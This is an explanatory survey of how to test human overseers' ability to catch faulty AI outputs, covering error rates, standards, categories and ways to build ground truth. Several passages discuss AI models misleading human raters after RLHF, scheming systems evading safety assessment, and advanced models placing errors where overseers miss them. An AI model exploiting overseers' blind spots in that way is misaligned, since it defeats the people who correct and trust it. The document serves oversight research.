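# Measuring how well people can check AI outputs

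## Why people check AI outputs and what a test of checking is

Human oversight of AI outputs means having people approve, rate or correct what an AI system produces. The person who does this, the overseer, judges whether an output such as an answer, a piece of code, a translation or a research report is correct or acceptable. Developers, companies and regulators depend on these judgements, often without knowing how reliable they are. Experimenters can measure this in the same way that an examiner tests whether a medical student can read X-rays. The examiner shows the student X-rays that other doctors have already diagnosed and counts the mistakes.

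### Where human verdicts enter

Developers use some human verdicts on AI outputs to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a human rater approves of it, and whether the reward model scores it highly. Training directly optimises only the reward model's score. Occasional mistakes by individual raters should largely cancel out over many ratings, but a mistake that most raters share will not, and training then favours outputs that benefit from it.

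Other verdicts come later, when somebody has to approve an output before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangements: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Human oversight is a legal safeguard under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, and it is also ordinary quality control. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Of these, 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. For code, *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes users' checking as tedious and manual. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results against expected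 ones, scale poorly in real use and may not suit the user's expertise.

Verdicts also serve as evidence about whether a system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on making their own successors safe. That research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). People have to judge how far each experimental result carries over to real use, and whether the evidence as a whole is enough. In physics, later experiments tend to expose a bad judgement, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could put a misaligned system into use before anyone has found the error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks of this kind.

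### When the model knows more than the overseer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes the current version of the problem under the heading "systematic human error" in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*. A model produces text, code or actions. Someone could in theory establish how good each output is, even if it isn't immediately obvious. Human raters say which outputs they prefer. They may also say how confident they are, and may have help from other AI systems, but the model is more expert at the task than the raters and their AI helpers. Developers then use the raters' judgements to shape the model. The question is how developers can get a model whose outputs are good despite the limits of the raters and their helpers.

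AISI lists several limits of human judges, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, in addition to lack of knowledge. In one of its examples, a model writes code for judges who cannot tell just from reading it whether or how the code will run.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep human supervision reliable when the model is more capable than the person at the task. These methods aim to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people can get right. For example, an AI assistant may help the rater, or two AI systems may argue for opposing answers in a debate before a human judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed studying such methods on tasks where specialists succeed but unaided laypeople and current models fail. Researchers call this design sandwiching.

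Nobody knows how far these methods can go. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, finds it hard to see how they would help average online crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory. But a much smaller gap between people's expertise and the work they check can also cause trouble. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which uses the related name "amplified oversight", takes the fact-checking of AI outputs as its test case and describes it as already challenging for people.

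In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision: "expertise-limited verification", biased judgement, contested values, limited attention and limited counterfactual reasoning. They think the human judgements that alignment training depends on are strikingly under-examined. In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, an overlapping group that also includes Voudouris and Roberts-Gaal asks what human feedback signals actually measure.

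### Producing and checking

People use weaker judges in the hope that checking is easier than producing, and it often is. Splitting 8,633 into two factors by hand may mean trying about two dozen primes, while checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Finding an apt quotation can take an afternoon, but confirming that it appears on the cited page takes a minute. Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, gives other easy checks, such as running a piece of code, redoing a sum on a calculator, or clicking a link to see whether the page exists. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve that task.

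These checks differ in what they establish. The multiplication shows whether the answer is right. Clicking the link shows that a page exists, but not whether it supports the claim. Running a program shows what it does only on the inputs someone tried, so a program can pass two or three simple tests and fail the rest. In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, students evaluating programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The benchmark the problems came from has an average of 34 tests per problem, designed by people without a time limit.

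A long argument is harder still to check, because a reader can reject it after finding one flaw but has to be satisfied that there are none before accepting it. A subtle flaw, such as a term that changes meaning between page 3 and page 30 or a theorem applied just outside its conditions, can be in a step that looks routine. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, separates bounded checks, which take less work than generating the output, from unbounded ones, such as deciding whether a purported proof proves its theorem, which require full competence in the subject. It cites Selden and Selden (2003) as evidence that undergraduates can be poor at judging proofs and may go by format, use of symbols or apparent authority instead of logical structure.

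There are also tasks that are harder to check than to do. In the recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives signatures as one counterexample, because writing your own is easier than deciding whether someone else's is genuine. Wei gives the example of naming a Dutch soccer player, where confirming an answer can take work even with a list of famous players to hand.

Leike nonetheless claims that evaluating is easier than producing for academic research, including research on AI alignment. *Ascertaining Learning* comes close to the opposite view, since it counts research-level argument among the tasks that have no bounded check. This disagreement matters less for measurement than it might seem, because "easier" refers only to effort. A reviewer might need a tenth of the author's effort and still approve half of the faulty papers, and anyone who relies on the reviewer needs to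 know how often that happens.

Experience with checking human work is not a safe guide to that error rate either. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates a model's remaining mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch, and that AI systems may also make mistakes unlike any that people make. An editor who has spent twenty years catching writers' errors may not be as good at catching a model's, so this skill needs to be measured separately for each output category, meaning a defined type of output such as factual claims, code changes or research reports.

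### The minimal test

The simplest useful test needs a set of AI outputs, the ground truth for each, and an overseer who accepts or rejects them one at a time. The ground truth is the correct verdict on an output, established independently of the overseer. Some outputs must be faulty and others sound, and the overseer must not know which are which. Each verdict then has one of four outcomes, because the overseer can accept or reject a sound output and can accept or reject a faulty one.

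| | Overseer rejects | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is faulty | Catch | Miss |
| Output is sound | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Suppose a chatbot gives the departure times of ten trains. The tester knows from the official timetable that three are wrong. A regular commuter checks the list without the timetable and rejects three of the times, two wrong and one right. The commuter has made two catches, one miss, one false alarm and six correct acceptances.

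The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer rejects, here two out of three, or 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the overseer rejects, here one out of seven, or about 14%. Neither rate is much use alone. A commuter who rejected all ten answers would catch every faulty one but also throw away seven good ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes the same point with a mathematical model of error detection, in which rejecting everything would detect every error if false alarms had no limit or penalty. A commuter who accepted all ten answers would raise no false alarms and catch no faulty answers, but would still be right seven times out of ten.

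The four cells come from signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, but researchers who borrow its terms do not all define them the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the overseers are themselves language models, a "hit" is a rejected error, which is a catch in the table above. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" is the acceptance of correct AI advice, and a "false alarm" is the acceptance of incorrect advice, which is a miss in the table. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong output that a person judges correct. Anyone comparing figures across studies has to first check which verdict each study counts as positive.

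An overseer can also catch an error by luck, because someone who is suspicious of everything will reject some faulty outputs without noticing the fault. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore also records whether an overseer who rejects an error names the criterion the output violated, and calls this a "right-reason hit". In the train example, the tester could ask the commuter for the train's correct time. This takes a little longer, but it shows whether the commuter knows the line or just distrusts chatbots in general.

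Noticing a fault is only part of the overseer's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task and distinguishes it from intervention, which requires the opportunity, capability and resources to stop, override or modify what the system does. The minimal test covers only detection, so an overseer could score well on it even if their workplace gives them no means of acting on a rejection.

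### Measuring the overseer, not the model

Most evaluations of AI use human verdicts to learn about the model. A test of checking uses them to learn about the overseer, and the model only supplies the material to check. The same verdicts can give quite different results for the model and the overseer. The commuter accepted seven of the ten train times, and the chatbot got seven of the ten right, so the approval rate equals the chatbot's accuracy. But the commuter accepted one wrong time and rejected one right time, and finding those mistakes requires comparing each verdict with the timetable.

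Wen and colleagues report correctness, human approval and human error separately. They gave people three minutes per question to judge a model's answers about long passages, using answers from before and after RLHF. When the model was trained with a reward model built for that task, approval rose by 6.0 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the answers before and 65.1% after, so the catch rate fell from 59% to about 35%. The evaluators came from the same pool and had the same time limit, but the answers they judged were different.

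Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raise a serious objection to the experiment's conclusion about training. They reviewed the code and report major bugs that made the RLHF set-up unrealistic and prone to this kind of failure. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. The objection does not seem to apply to the scoring, or to the observation that people with the same instructions caught far fewer errors in one set of wrong answers than in another. An overseer's catch rate on one kind of output may therefore not hold for outputs from a differently trained model.

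Asking overseers how sure they are is much easier than testing them, but it measures their confidence rather than their accuracy. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. The participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes per question on online research. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong. The pattern persisted among participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

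Their confidence carried some information about the truth, because it moved towards the model's answer less when the model was wrong than when it was right. But even when the model was wrong, their confidence still moved towards its answer on average, and a manager who had asked these people whether the research had helped would probably have heard that it had. The way experimenters set bonuses can also distort the confidence people report. Wen and colleagues set theirs to discourage evaluators from choosing 50%, and warn that the confidence figures they collected are not true probabilities.

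## Choosing the standard and the range of outputs

Whether a catch rate of 67% makes the commuter fit to check train times depends on the standard we choose and which of the chatbot's answers it applies to. An absolute standard requires the overseer to stay within a fixed error limit, while a relative one requires the overseer to do well compared with the model. Either standard can apply to all the model's outputs or to a single category of them. That gives four different claims, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

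### Four claims about an overseer

Take a model M and a category k, such as proofs. Write D(M, k) for the distribution of outputs that M produces in that category in ordinary use, and D(M) for the distribution of everything M produces. For an output x from D(M, k):

- miss(M, k) = P(overseer accepts x, given that x is faulty)
- false(M, k) = P(overseer rejects x, given that x is sound)
- err(M, k) = P(x is faulty) × miss(M, k) + P(x is sound) × false(M, k)

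The miss rate is one minus the catch rate, and err is the share of all verdicts that are wrong. Leaving out the k gives the same quantities for D(M). Let α be the highest acceptable miss rate, β the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and ref the share of wrong verdicts that some comparison would give on the same outputs. The four claims are then:

| | One category | All outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | miss(M, k) ≤ α and false(M, k) ≤ β | miss(M) ≤ α and false(M) ≤ β |
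| Relative | err(M, k) < ref(M, k) | err(M) < ref(M) |

The relative claims use one combined error because the most common comparison is accepting every output, which produces no false alarms. Anyone who rejects even one sound output therefore can't beat it on both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. A tester who worries more about misses can weight them more heavily.

Absolute claims need both limits. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether plans for AI agents were safe. Groups with either of two kinds of AI help were less accurate than groups without help on detailed unsafe plans (81.2% and 84.9%, against 89.7%), but more accurate on safe plans. If most plans are safe, overall accuracy can rise even as people mistake more unsafe plans for safe ones.

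The limits α and β stay the same when a developer replaces M with a better model, but the overseer needs a new test.

### Three meanings of "relative"

Suppose a hospital pharmacist checks 1,000 of a chatbot's answers about drug interactions, of which 100 are faulty. The pharmacist rejects 60 of the faulty answers and 27 of the sound ones, so 933 verdicts are right. Whether that is good enough relative to the chatbot depends on which comparison is used.

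The deference baseline, accepting every answer, would be right 900 times, so the pharmacist beats it. The chatbot's own judgement is harder to beat. To measure it, the tester shows the chatbot each answer in a fresh session and has it accept or reject the answer. If it rejects 75 of the faulty answers and 18 of the sound ones, it is right 957 times, which is more often than the pharmacist.

"Relative" can also mean good enough for a stated gap in capability. If the chatbot scores 20 points higher than the hospital's pharmacists on a specialist exam, the hospital might require them to catch at least half of the faults at that gap. The miss limit then depends on the gap g, and the claim is miss(M, k) ≤ α(g).

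| Standard | Requirement | Pharmacist | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | At most 10% misses and 5% false alarms | Fails (40% and 3%) | Whether the pharmacist's approval is enough to release an answer |
| Better than accepting everything | More than 90.0% of verdicts right | Passes (93.3%) | Whether to let the pharmacist overrule the chatbot at all |
| Better than the model's own judgement | More than 95.7% of verdicts right | Fails (93.3%) | Whether a person or the model should do the checking |
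| Good enough for a stated gap | At least 50% of faults caught at a 20-point gap | Passes (60%) | Which models the pharmacist may supervise |

The same pharmacist could pass the absolute standard and fail the easiest relative one. If next year's chatbot gets only 5 answers in 1,000 wrong, and the pharmacist rejects all 5 along with 30 correct answers, both error rates are within the limits. But the pharmacist is right 970 times, while accepting every answer would have been right 995 times. The hospital might still want the check if one wrong answer could kill a patient.

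*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes three ways oversight can be effective, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them, and researchers can measure this against an absolute standard. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, and showing this requires comparing the pair with each alone. But *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

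Losing to the model on total score does not make a person's verdicts worthless, though. Shi and colleagues gave 3,957 questions to people and to Claude Sonnet. The people, voting in groups of three, got 62.5% right and Sonnet got 65.3%. But the people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. The totals reveal only the difference between those two shares, 2.8 points in Sonnet's favour. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. (The near-tie is partly a product of selection, because the researchers kept only datasets on which the models they screened scored below 70%.)

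Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose using these differences by assigning each item to whichever of the person or the AI is likely to rate it better. It is hard to predict which will do better on a given item. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations of rules for choosing between the two answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each configuration after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better single source.

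A capability gap is awkward because the same gap may matter in one category and not in another. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), AI models checked the answers of other models. On TriviaQA, which has open trivia questions, checkers that were further ahead of the answering model were better at separating right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of 0.63). On MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions, the correlation was only 0.12 and could easily be due to chance. These checkers weren't people, but the result is a reason to state the gap and the limit α(g) separately for each category.

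### What an overall figure leaves out

Suppose an overseer judges 900 simple outputs with 96% accuracy and 100 proofs with 55% accuracy. That makes 864 + 55 = 919 right verdicts out of 1,000, or 91.9% overall. An organisation that required 90% overall accuracy would let this person approve proofs, even though their verdicts on proofs are little better than chance. The overall figure also depends on the mix of outputs. With 500 of each kind, the same person would score 75.5% overall, even though their accuracy on each kind hadn't changed.

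Separate error rates for faulty and sound outputs would give more warning. Suppose 50 of the simple outputs and 50 of the proofs are faulty. The overseer catches 40 of the faulty simple outputs and raises 26 false alarms, but catches only 5 of the faulty proofs and accepts every sound proof. These numbers fit the accuracies above, and the overall catch rate is 45%. That rate would alarm the organisation but wouldn't show that proofs were the problem. If "competent over all outputs" means competent in every category, the overseer has to pass in each one, and a pooled figure can't establish that.

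Spreads this wide occur in practice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) report that people were 49.9% accurate over eight datasets, ranging from 12.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 83.3% on Hidden Agenda, a deception-detection dataset. Hidden Agenda was the only dataset on which people beat the AI, GPT-5-mini, and they did so by one item out of 60. In most of these tasks people answered questions rather than checking outputs, so the figures are not catch rates, but there is little reason to expect catch rates to vary less.

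Averages can also hide changes. When people in the study by Shi and colleagues saw three candidate answers from an AI, with reasons, their overall accuracy was 61.7%, almost the same as without help. But with this help, accuracy rose by more than 30 points on a dataset about bias and fairness and fell by 26.3 points on one about facts. The overall figure weights each dataset by its number of questions, so a cultural knowledge dataset with 1,227 questions counts far more than the bias dataset, which has only 120. An overseer's actual workload could have a very different mix of questions.

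### Drawing the categories

Most studies group outputs by task, but tasks with the same name can be very different. On the three deception datasets that Xu and colleagues used, people scored 83.3% (Hidden Agenda), 73.3% (Web of Lies) and 42.2% (SHADE-Arena). The researchers merged the three when they set thresholds for choosing between the human and the AI answer, because each had little data. That was reasonable, but saying that people are "66% accurate at detecting deception" would not accurately describe their performance on any of the three.

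A tester can also group results by kind of error, such as wrong figures, missing cases or unsafe steps. This shows which errors an overseer tends to miss, but it works only for the catch rate, because sound outputs contain no error to classify. The tester has to calculate the false-alarm rate for the task as a whole. The grouping is also little help in deciding who should check a new output, because nobody yet knows what kind of error it contains, if any.

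Grouping by difficulty needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the overseer's own verdicts. Otherwise the hard outputs are the ones the overseer got wrong, and the overseer will necessarily seem competent on the easy ones. Possible measures include the time an expert needs and the model's confidence. Xu and colleagues picked out the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, and people without help got only 28.4% of these right. Part of the drop from 49.9% comes from a change in the mix of datasets, since the researchers took the bottom 20% from one of the harder datasets and the bottom 10% from the others. Length is the easiest measure to obtain, but it is crude. Forty pages of routine documentation may be easier to check than half a page of proof, so length is more useful for grouping outputs within a type of task than as a substitute for grouping by task.

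Whatever the categories are based on, the tester should be able to assign an output to one before anyone has judged it, because an organisation that relies on the results will have to do the same when it decides whose approval an output needs.

The tester should also choose the categories before seeing any results. Suppose an overseer guesses on every output, with an even chance of being right each time, and the tester divides the outputs into 20 categories of ten. The overseer has about a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more right in a given category, and about a two in three chance of doing so in at least one of the 20. A tester who searches the results for a category the overseer seems to check well will probably find one, and will need new outputs from that category to learn whether the strength is real.

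How well people check outputs in categories where ground truth is easy to establish may not show how well they check the rest. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, suggest comparing human judgement with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but warn that the results may not carry over to fields without such answers. UK AISI's alignment team similarly worries that tasks people can oversee easily may be unusually favourable to the methods under test and so hide how those methods fail.

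### Why a good average allows a terrible worst case

Even a carefully drawn category contains faults of many types. If type j makes up a share s(j) of the faults and the overseer misses a share m(j) of that type, the miss rate for the category is the sum of s(j) × m(j) over all types. A limit of α on that sum guarantees only that m(j) ≤ α / s(j). With α at 5%, the overseer can miss at most a quarter of a type that makes up 20% of the faults. For a type that makes up 2%, the formula gives 2.5, so the overseer could miss every fault of that type and still pass, because those misses add only 2 percentage points to the miss rate.

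This does little harm while the type stays rare and its faults are no worse than others. But the model may not keep producing the same mix. If it started making only that type of fault, the overseer's miss rate would rise from under 5% to 100%. A worst-case claim about the miss rate must hold for every distribution of outputs the model might produce, and a sample from one distribution cannot establish that. UK AISI's team points out that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as occurring at random according to the data, whereas the worst case for safety is an advanced model that can control where they occur.

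Buhl and colleagues therefore rely on a limit on the average error rate only where the stakes are low, meaning that a few decisions can do only a little damage. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, concerns an AI research agent trained through debate by its developer. They assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, then consider how few bad actions could add up to an unacceptable outcome. An error rate of 1% over 10,000 actions allows 100 bad ones, which might be tolerable if a disaster would take 5,000 but not if it would take one. Buhl and colleagues do not specify how low the rate of systematic human error has to be.

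### Errors that are few but in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a procedure that would be safe even if people are reliably wrong about some things. He assumes that people wrongly answer at most a fraction ε of the questions in a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

Irving's procedure is a debate in which one AI system, Alice, argues that a statement is true and another, Bob, tries to refute it. A person answers smaller questions that the argument depends on. Irving adds a rule that lets Bob overwrite the person's answers on any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of μ. If Alice can still win against the best possible Bob, her argument does not depend on any small set of human answers being correct. The result holds for debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving is less confident that it holds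 for realistic ones.

Much depends on whether μ is the distribution of questions that people normally receive or the distribution that trained debaters send them. Irving stresses that these are very different. People might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but if debaters learned to draw half their questions from that 1%, people would be wrong at least half the time. He notes that developers can always observe the questions debaters send but may not know the natural distribution. Ordinary tests of how well people check outputs have the same problem, which is why D(M, k) above refers to outputs that the model actually produces.

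In the comments, Wei Dai, a longstanding writer on AI alignment, asks how anyone would set ε when many questions have no true answers available to compare with the human ones. Irving gives two replies. Sometimes a team with more expertise and time can produce better answers, which gives some information about ε if μ is known, though he says μ is hard to know. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the procedure stops making progress on the work they need, then lower it a little. He admits that this "isn't amazing". Unlike the first method, it doesn't involve measuring the overseer. It determines how much human error the procedure tolerates, but people may make more errors than that.

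Wei Dai also suspects that very few arguments would survive Bob's rewriting if Bob can choose his set after seeing the statement under debate. If there are a million possible questions, all equally likely under μ, and ε is 1%, Bob can overwrite 10,000 answers. If Alice's argument depends on 200 answers, he can overwrite them all. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thinks a single number is too simple, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a predictable direction. An ε measured on rested volunteers could therefore be too low for people in a busy office.

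### Distinctions that the overseer cannot draw

Overseers miss some faults because they cannot tell the faulty output from a sound one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a mathematical theory on this idea. Every evaluator, whether a person or an AI system, divides possible inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart, and it always gives members of the same group the same verdict.

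Mahran's worked example has twenty possible solutions to a problem: for each final answer from 0 to 9, one solution has valid reasoning and one has flawed reasoning. A judge who reads only the final answer cannot tell the two solutions in a pair apart, so a judge who accepts the valid one also accepts the flawed one. If the task is to reject flawed reasoning, the catch rate on any pair therefore equals the false-alarm rate, and more care or practice at reading final answers will not change that.

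An evaluator can therefore certify only distinctions that it can draw itself. The judge in the example could not establish that an AI system notices flawed reasoning, because a system that notices it and one that doesn't can give replies that look the same to the judge. Adding a second judge who also reads only the answers doesn't help, but adding one who reads only the reasoning does, because together the two judges can tell all twenty solutions apart.

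Overseers cannot find these blind spots by introspection either. Someone who sees the two solutions separately and cannot tell them apart has no way of knowing that they differ. Asking overseers which outputs they find hard will therefore miss the faults they never notice, so the tester needs ground truth from a person or a check that can tell the solutions apart.

The theory makes the strong assumptions that the same input always produces the same verdict, that nothing carries over from one judgement to the next, and that two inputs are either fully distinguishable or not distinguishable at all. People don't behave like this. A reviewer may miss a flaw on Friday afternoon that they would have caught on Monday morning, or may vaguely sense that a step is wrong without being sure. Mahran acknowledges that real discrimination is noisy and graded, and leaves open how well the results extend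 to it. He also treats the ability to draw a distinction as necessary but not sufficient for competence, so the theory can show that someone is unfit to check a category, but not that they are fit. A mathematician who can follow every step of a proof may still accept a bad one, and a test is needed to find out how often that happens.

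## Building a test with known answers

To measure how often a mathematician accepts bad proofs, a tester needs some proofs and must know which ones are bad. Finding that out is often the most expensive part of a test, because outputs that are hard for the overseer to judge tend to be hard for the tester too. The tester can get the answers from experts, a computer or documents the overseer can't see, plant the errors, or wait until the answers become known. Each method favours certain kinds of error, so the same overseer may catch a different share of errors in different tests.

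### Experts who mark natural errors

The most direct method is to collect a model's real outputs and pay experts to identify the errors. These are natural errors, meaning the model made them without being told to. The method works in any field that has experts, including law and medicine, where no program can check whether an output is correct.

Building such a test mainly takes experts' time. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked two clinicians to examine each of GPT-4's answers to 319 difficult medical exam questions. The clinicians could search online and reported a median of 29 minutes per question, so the set took roughly 300 hours of their combined time. On 97 of the questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the exam's key. These questions may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or the mostly British clinicians may have followed different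 standards from the American exam. The researchers marked all 97 as unreliable and used the other 222.

Excluding disputed outputs probably makes a test easier than real work, where the overseer has to judge those too. In another part of *FindTheFlaws*, experts reviewed 4,843 sentences from AI-written arguments, and about 18% counted as "ambiguous" because only one reviewer objected to them.

Experts' expectations may also affect their marks. After the first 149 medical questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of this set right. One clinician, who reviewed every question, agreed with the model 69.1% of the time before being told this and 57.6% afterward. The other clinicians, who shared the second review, showed no such change. Not telling experts how common errors are would avoid this problem.

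Experts can only mark errors they notice. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used a set of bugs that OpenAI's raters had found in ChatGPT's code during their ordinary work. These bugs were typically easier for people to spot than planted ones, probably because a person had already caught each of them.

### Planted errors

The tester can also plant a fault in a sound output. The tester then knows exactly where the fault is, can choose its type and severity, and can keep the original as a matching sound output. Planting faults suits any category that has sound outputs available. It takes less work than searching for natural errors, though planting subtle faults still takes skill.

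McAleese's team paid contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and to explain each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The team also asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. These bugs were harder for people to find, and more severe on average, than the natural bugs that raters had already caught.

In two other comparisons, by contrast, planted errors were caught more often than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 AI models review code for computer hardware. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 that a program had planted, for example by swapping one operator for another. Mahmud suggests that such a planted bug changes a single visible symbol, while a natural one is embedded in code that a model generated to look right. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL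 Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on database queries. Checks that relied on an AI judge stopped 70–90% of planted errors, but the overall score stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had actually produced. That score also stopped at least a third of the unaltered correct answers, so some planted errors would have been stopped whatever their content.

The reviewers in these two studies were not people, so the gap for human overseers could be larger or smaller. But the results don't really conflict with OpenAI's. OpenAI's contractors were trying to fool a critic, and they made harder bugs than a program that swapped operators. OpenAI also compared its planted bugs only with natural ones that somebody had caught, whereas Mahmud's natural bugs came from failed tests and could include bugs that no reader would notice. A tester who plants errors should include some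 natural ones and report the two catch rates separately.

Planted errors can also look unnatural, which makes them easier to spot. If someone changes a figure in a report's table but not in its conclusion, an overseer can spot the mismatch without knowing which figure is right. The database study avoided this by running each altered query and having the model rewrite its answer to fit the new result. McAleese and colleagues trained models to guess whether someone had tampered with code, and found that small ones struggled.

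The number and mix of planted errors also affect the results. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the testers planted 12 errors per scientific paper, at three levels of severity, spread them over three copies, and kept a fourth copy clean to measure false alarms. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 planted errors, sampled evenly across categories, and no measure of false alarms. The AI systems in that test struggled most with omissions. Nobody knows whether real papers suffer mainly from omissions, but if they do, the test overstates how well those systems would do on them.

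### Answers that a computer can check

Programs suit this kind of test because the tester can run them. Most of the work is in writing good software tests, and after that each new output takes little effort to check. Software can also check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem. *FindTheFlaws* includes sentences in Lojban, whose grammar a parser can check.

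The method favours faults that show up when the program runs. Code that is insecure or impossible to maintain may pass every test, and an overseer who rejects it for that reason will seem to have raised a false alarm. A failed test doesn't always mean faulty code either. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of supposedly sound and buggy modules and examined the modules that had failed by a small margin. In six pairs, the "buggy" module worked like the sound one and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. These six pairs, 5% of the total, accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers had apparently missed. Testers should therefore recheck any output that nearly every overseer gets wrong.

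### Information withheld from the overseer

An experimenter can create a gap in knowledge by withholding information from the judges. In several experiments on debate, judges answered multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that they had not read. Ground truth is easy to obtain because anyone who reads the story can supply it, and the experimenter can adjust the difficulty by showing judges more or less of the text. The same approach suits summaries, case files and other outputs based on documents that a busy overseer would not read in full.

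However, the overseer lacks only a document, and would probably see the fault at once if given the right page. Someone who doesn't understand a proof, by contrast, may be unable to judge it even with every line in front of them. McAleese and colleagues call the story experiments a "toy setting", though an invaluable one for early research. Recchia and colleagues likewise doubt that success on tasks made hard by artificially limiting information will readily carry over to more complex problems.

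### Outcomes that become known later

Sometimes the tester only has to wait for an error to become public. Scientific papers are the main example, since authors withdraw or correct some of them, but few of these cases are usable. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started from 6,018 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of critical errors. Only 2,190 of the withdrawal notices clearly stated the error, and further filtering left 1,225 cases. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) used only errors that authors had acknowledged or that had led them to retract the paper, which left 91 errors in 83 manuscripts.

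Drawing test items from withdrawn or corrected papers selects errors that somebody found and admitted. It also provides no outputs known to be sound, because a paper that nobody has withdrawn may have had few careful readers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. AI checkers flagged several supposed errors per paper that matched none of the known ones. These may be false alarms, but some could be real errors that the authors never noticed, and only an expert could tell.

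Human overseers might also find the answer by looking up the withdrawal notice, so a tester has to hide the paper's identity or restrict searching. A more basic problem is that humans wrote the papers in these collections. For AI outputs such as forecasts or code in daily use, testers may learn whether the output was correct only after the developer has replaced the model.

### FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* combines several of these methods. It has five main datasets, one of which, CELS, covers law, Lojban and surgery. The sizes below come from the conference version (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026). "Usable" means the experts considered the question and its answer choices unambiguous.

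| Dataset | Material | Where the flaws come from | Usable / total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Answers to medical exam questions | GPT-4's natural errors | 222 / 319 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Step-by-step solutions to graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafts, mostly with experts' revisions | 382 / 396 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Worked solutions in mathematics, science, engineering and finance | GPT-4 planted them and researchers reviewed them | 190 / 190 |
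| Python650 | Arguments for and against short programs | Bugs that GPT-4 planted, and its faulty arguments about the programs | 1,266 / 1,296 |
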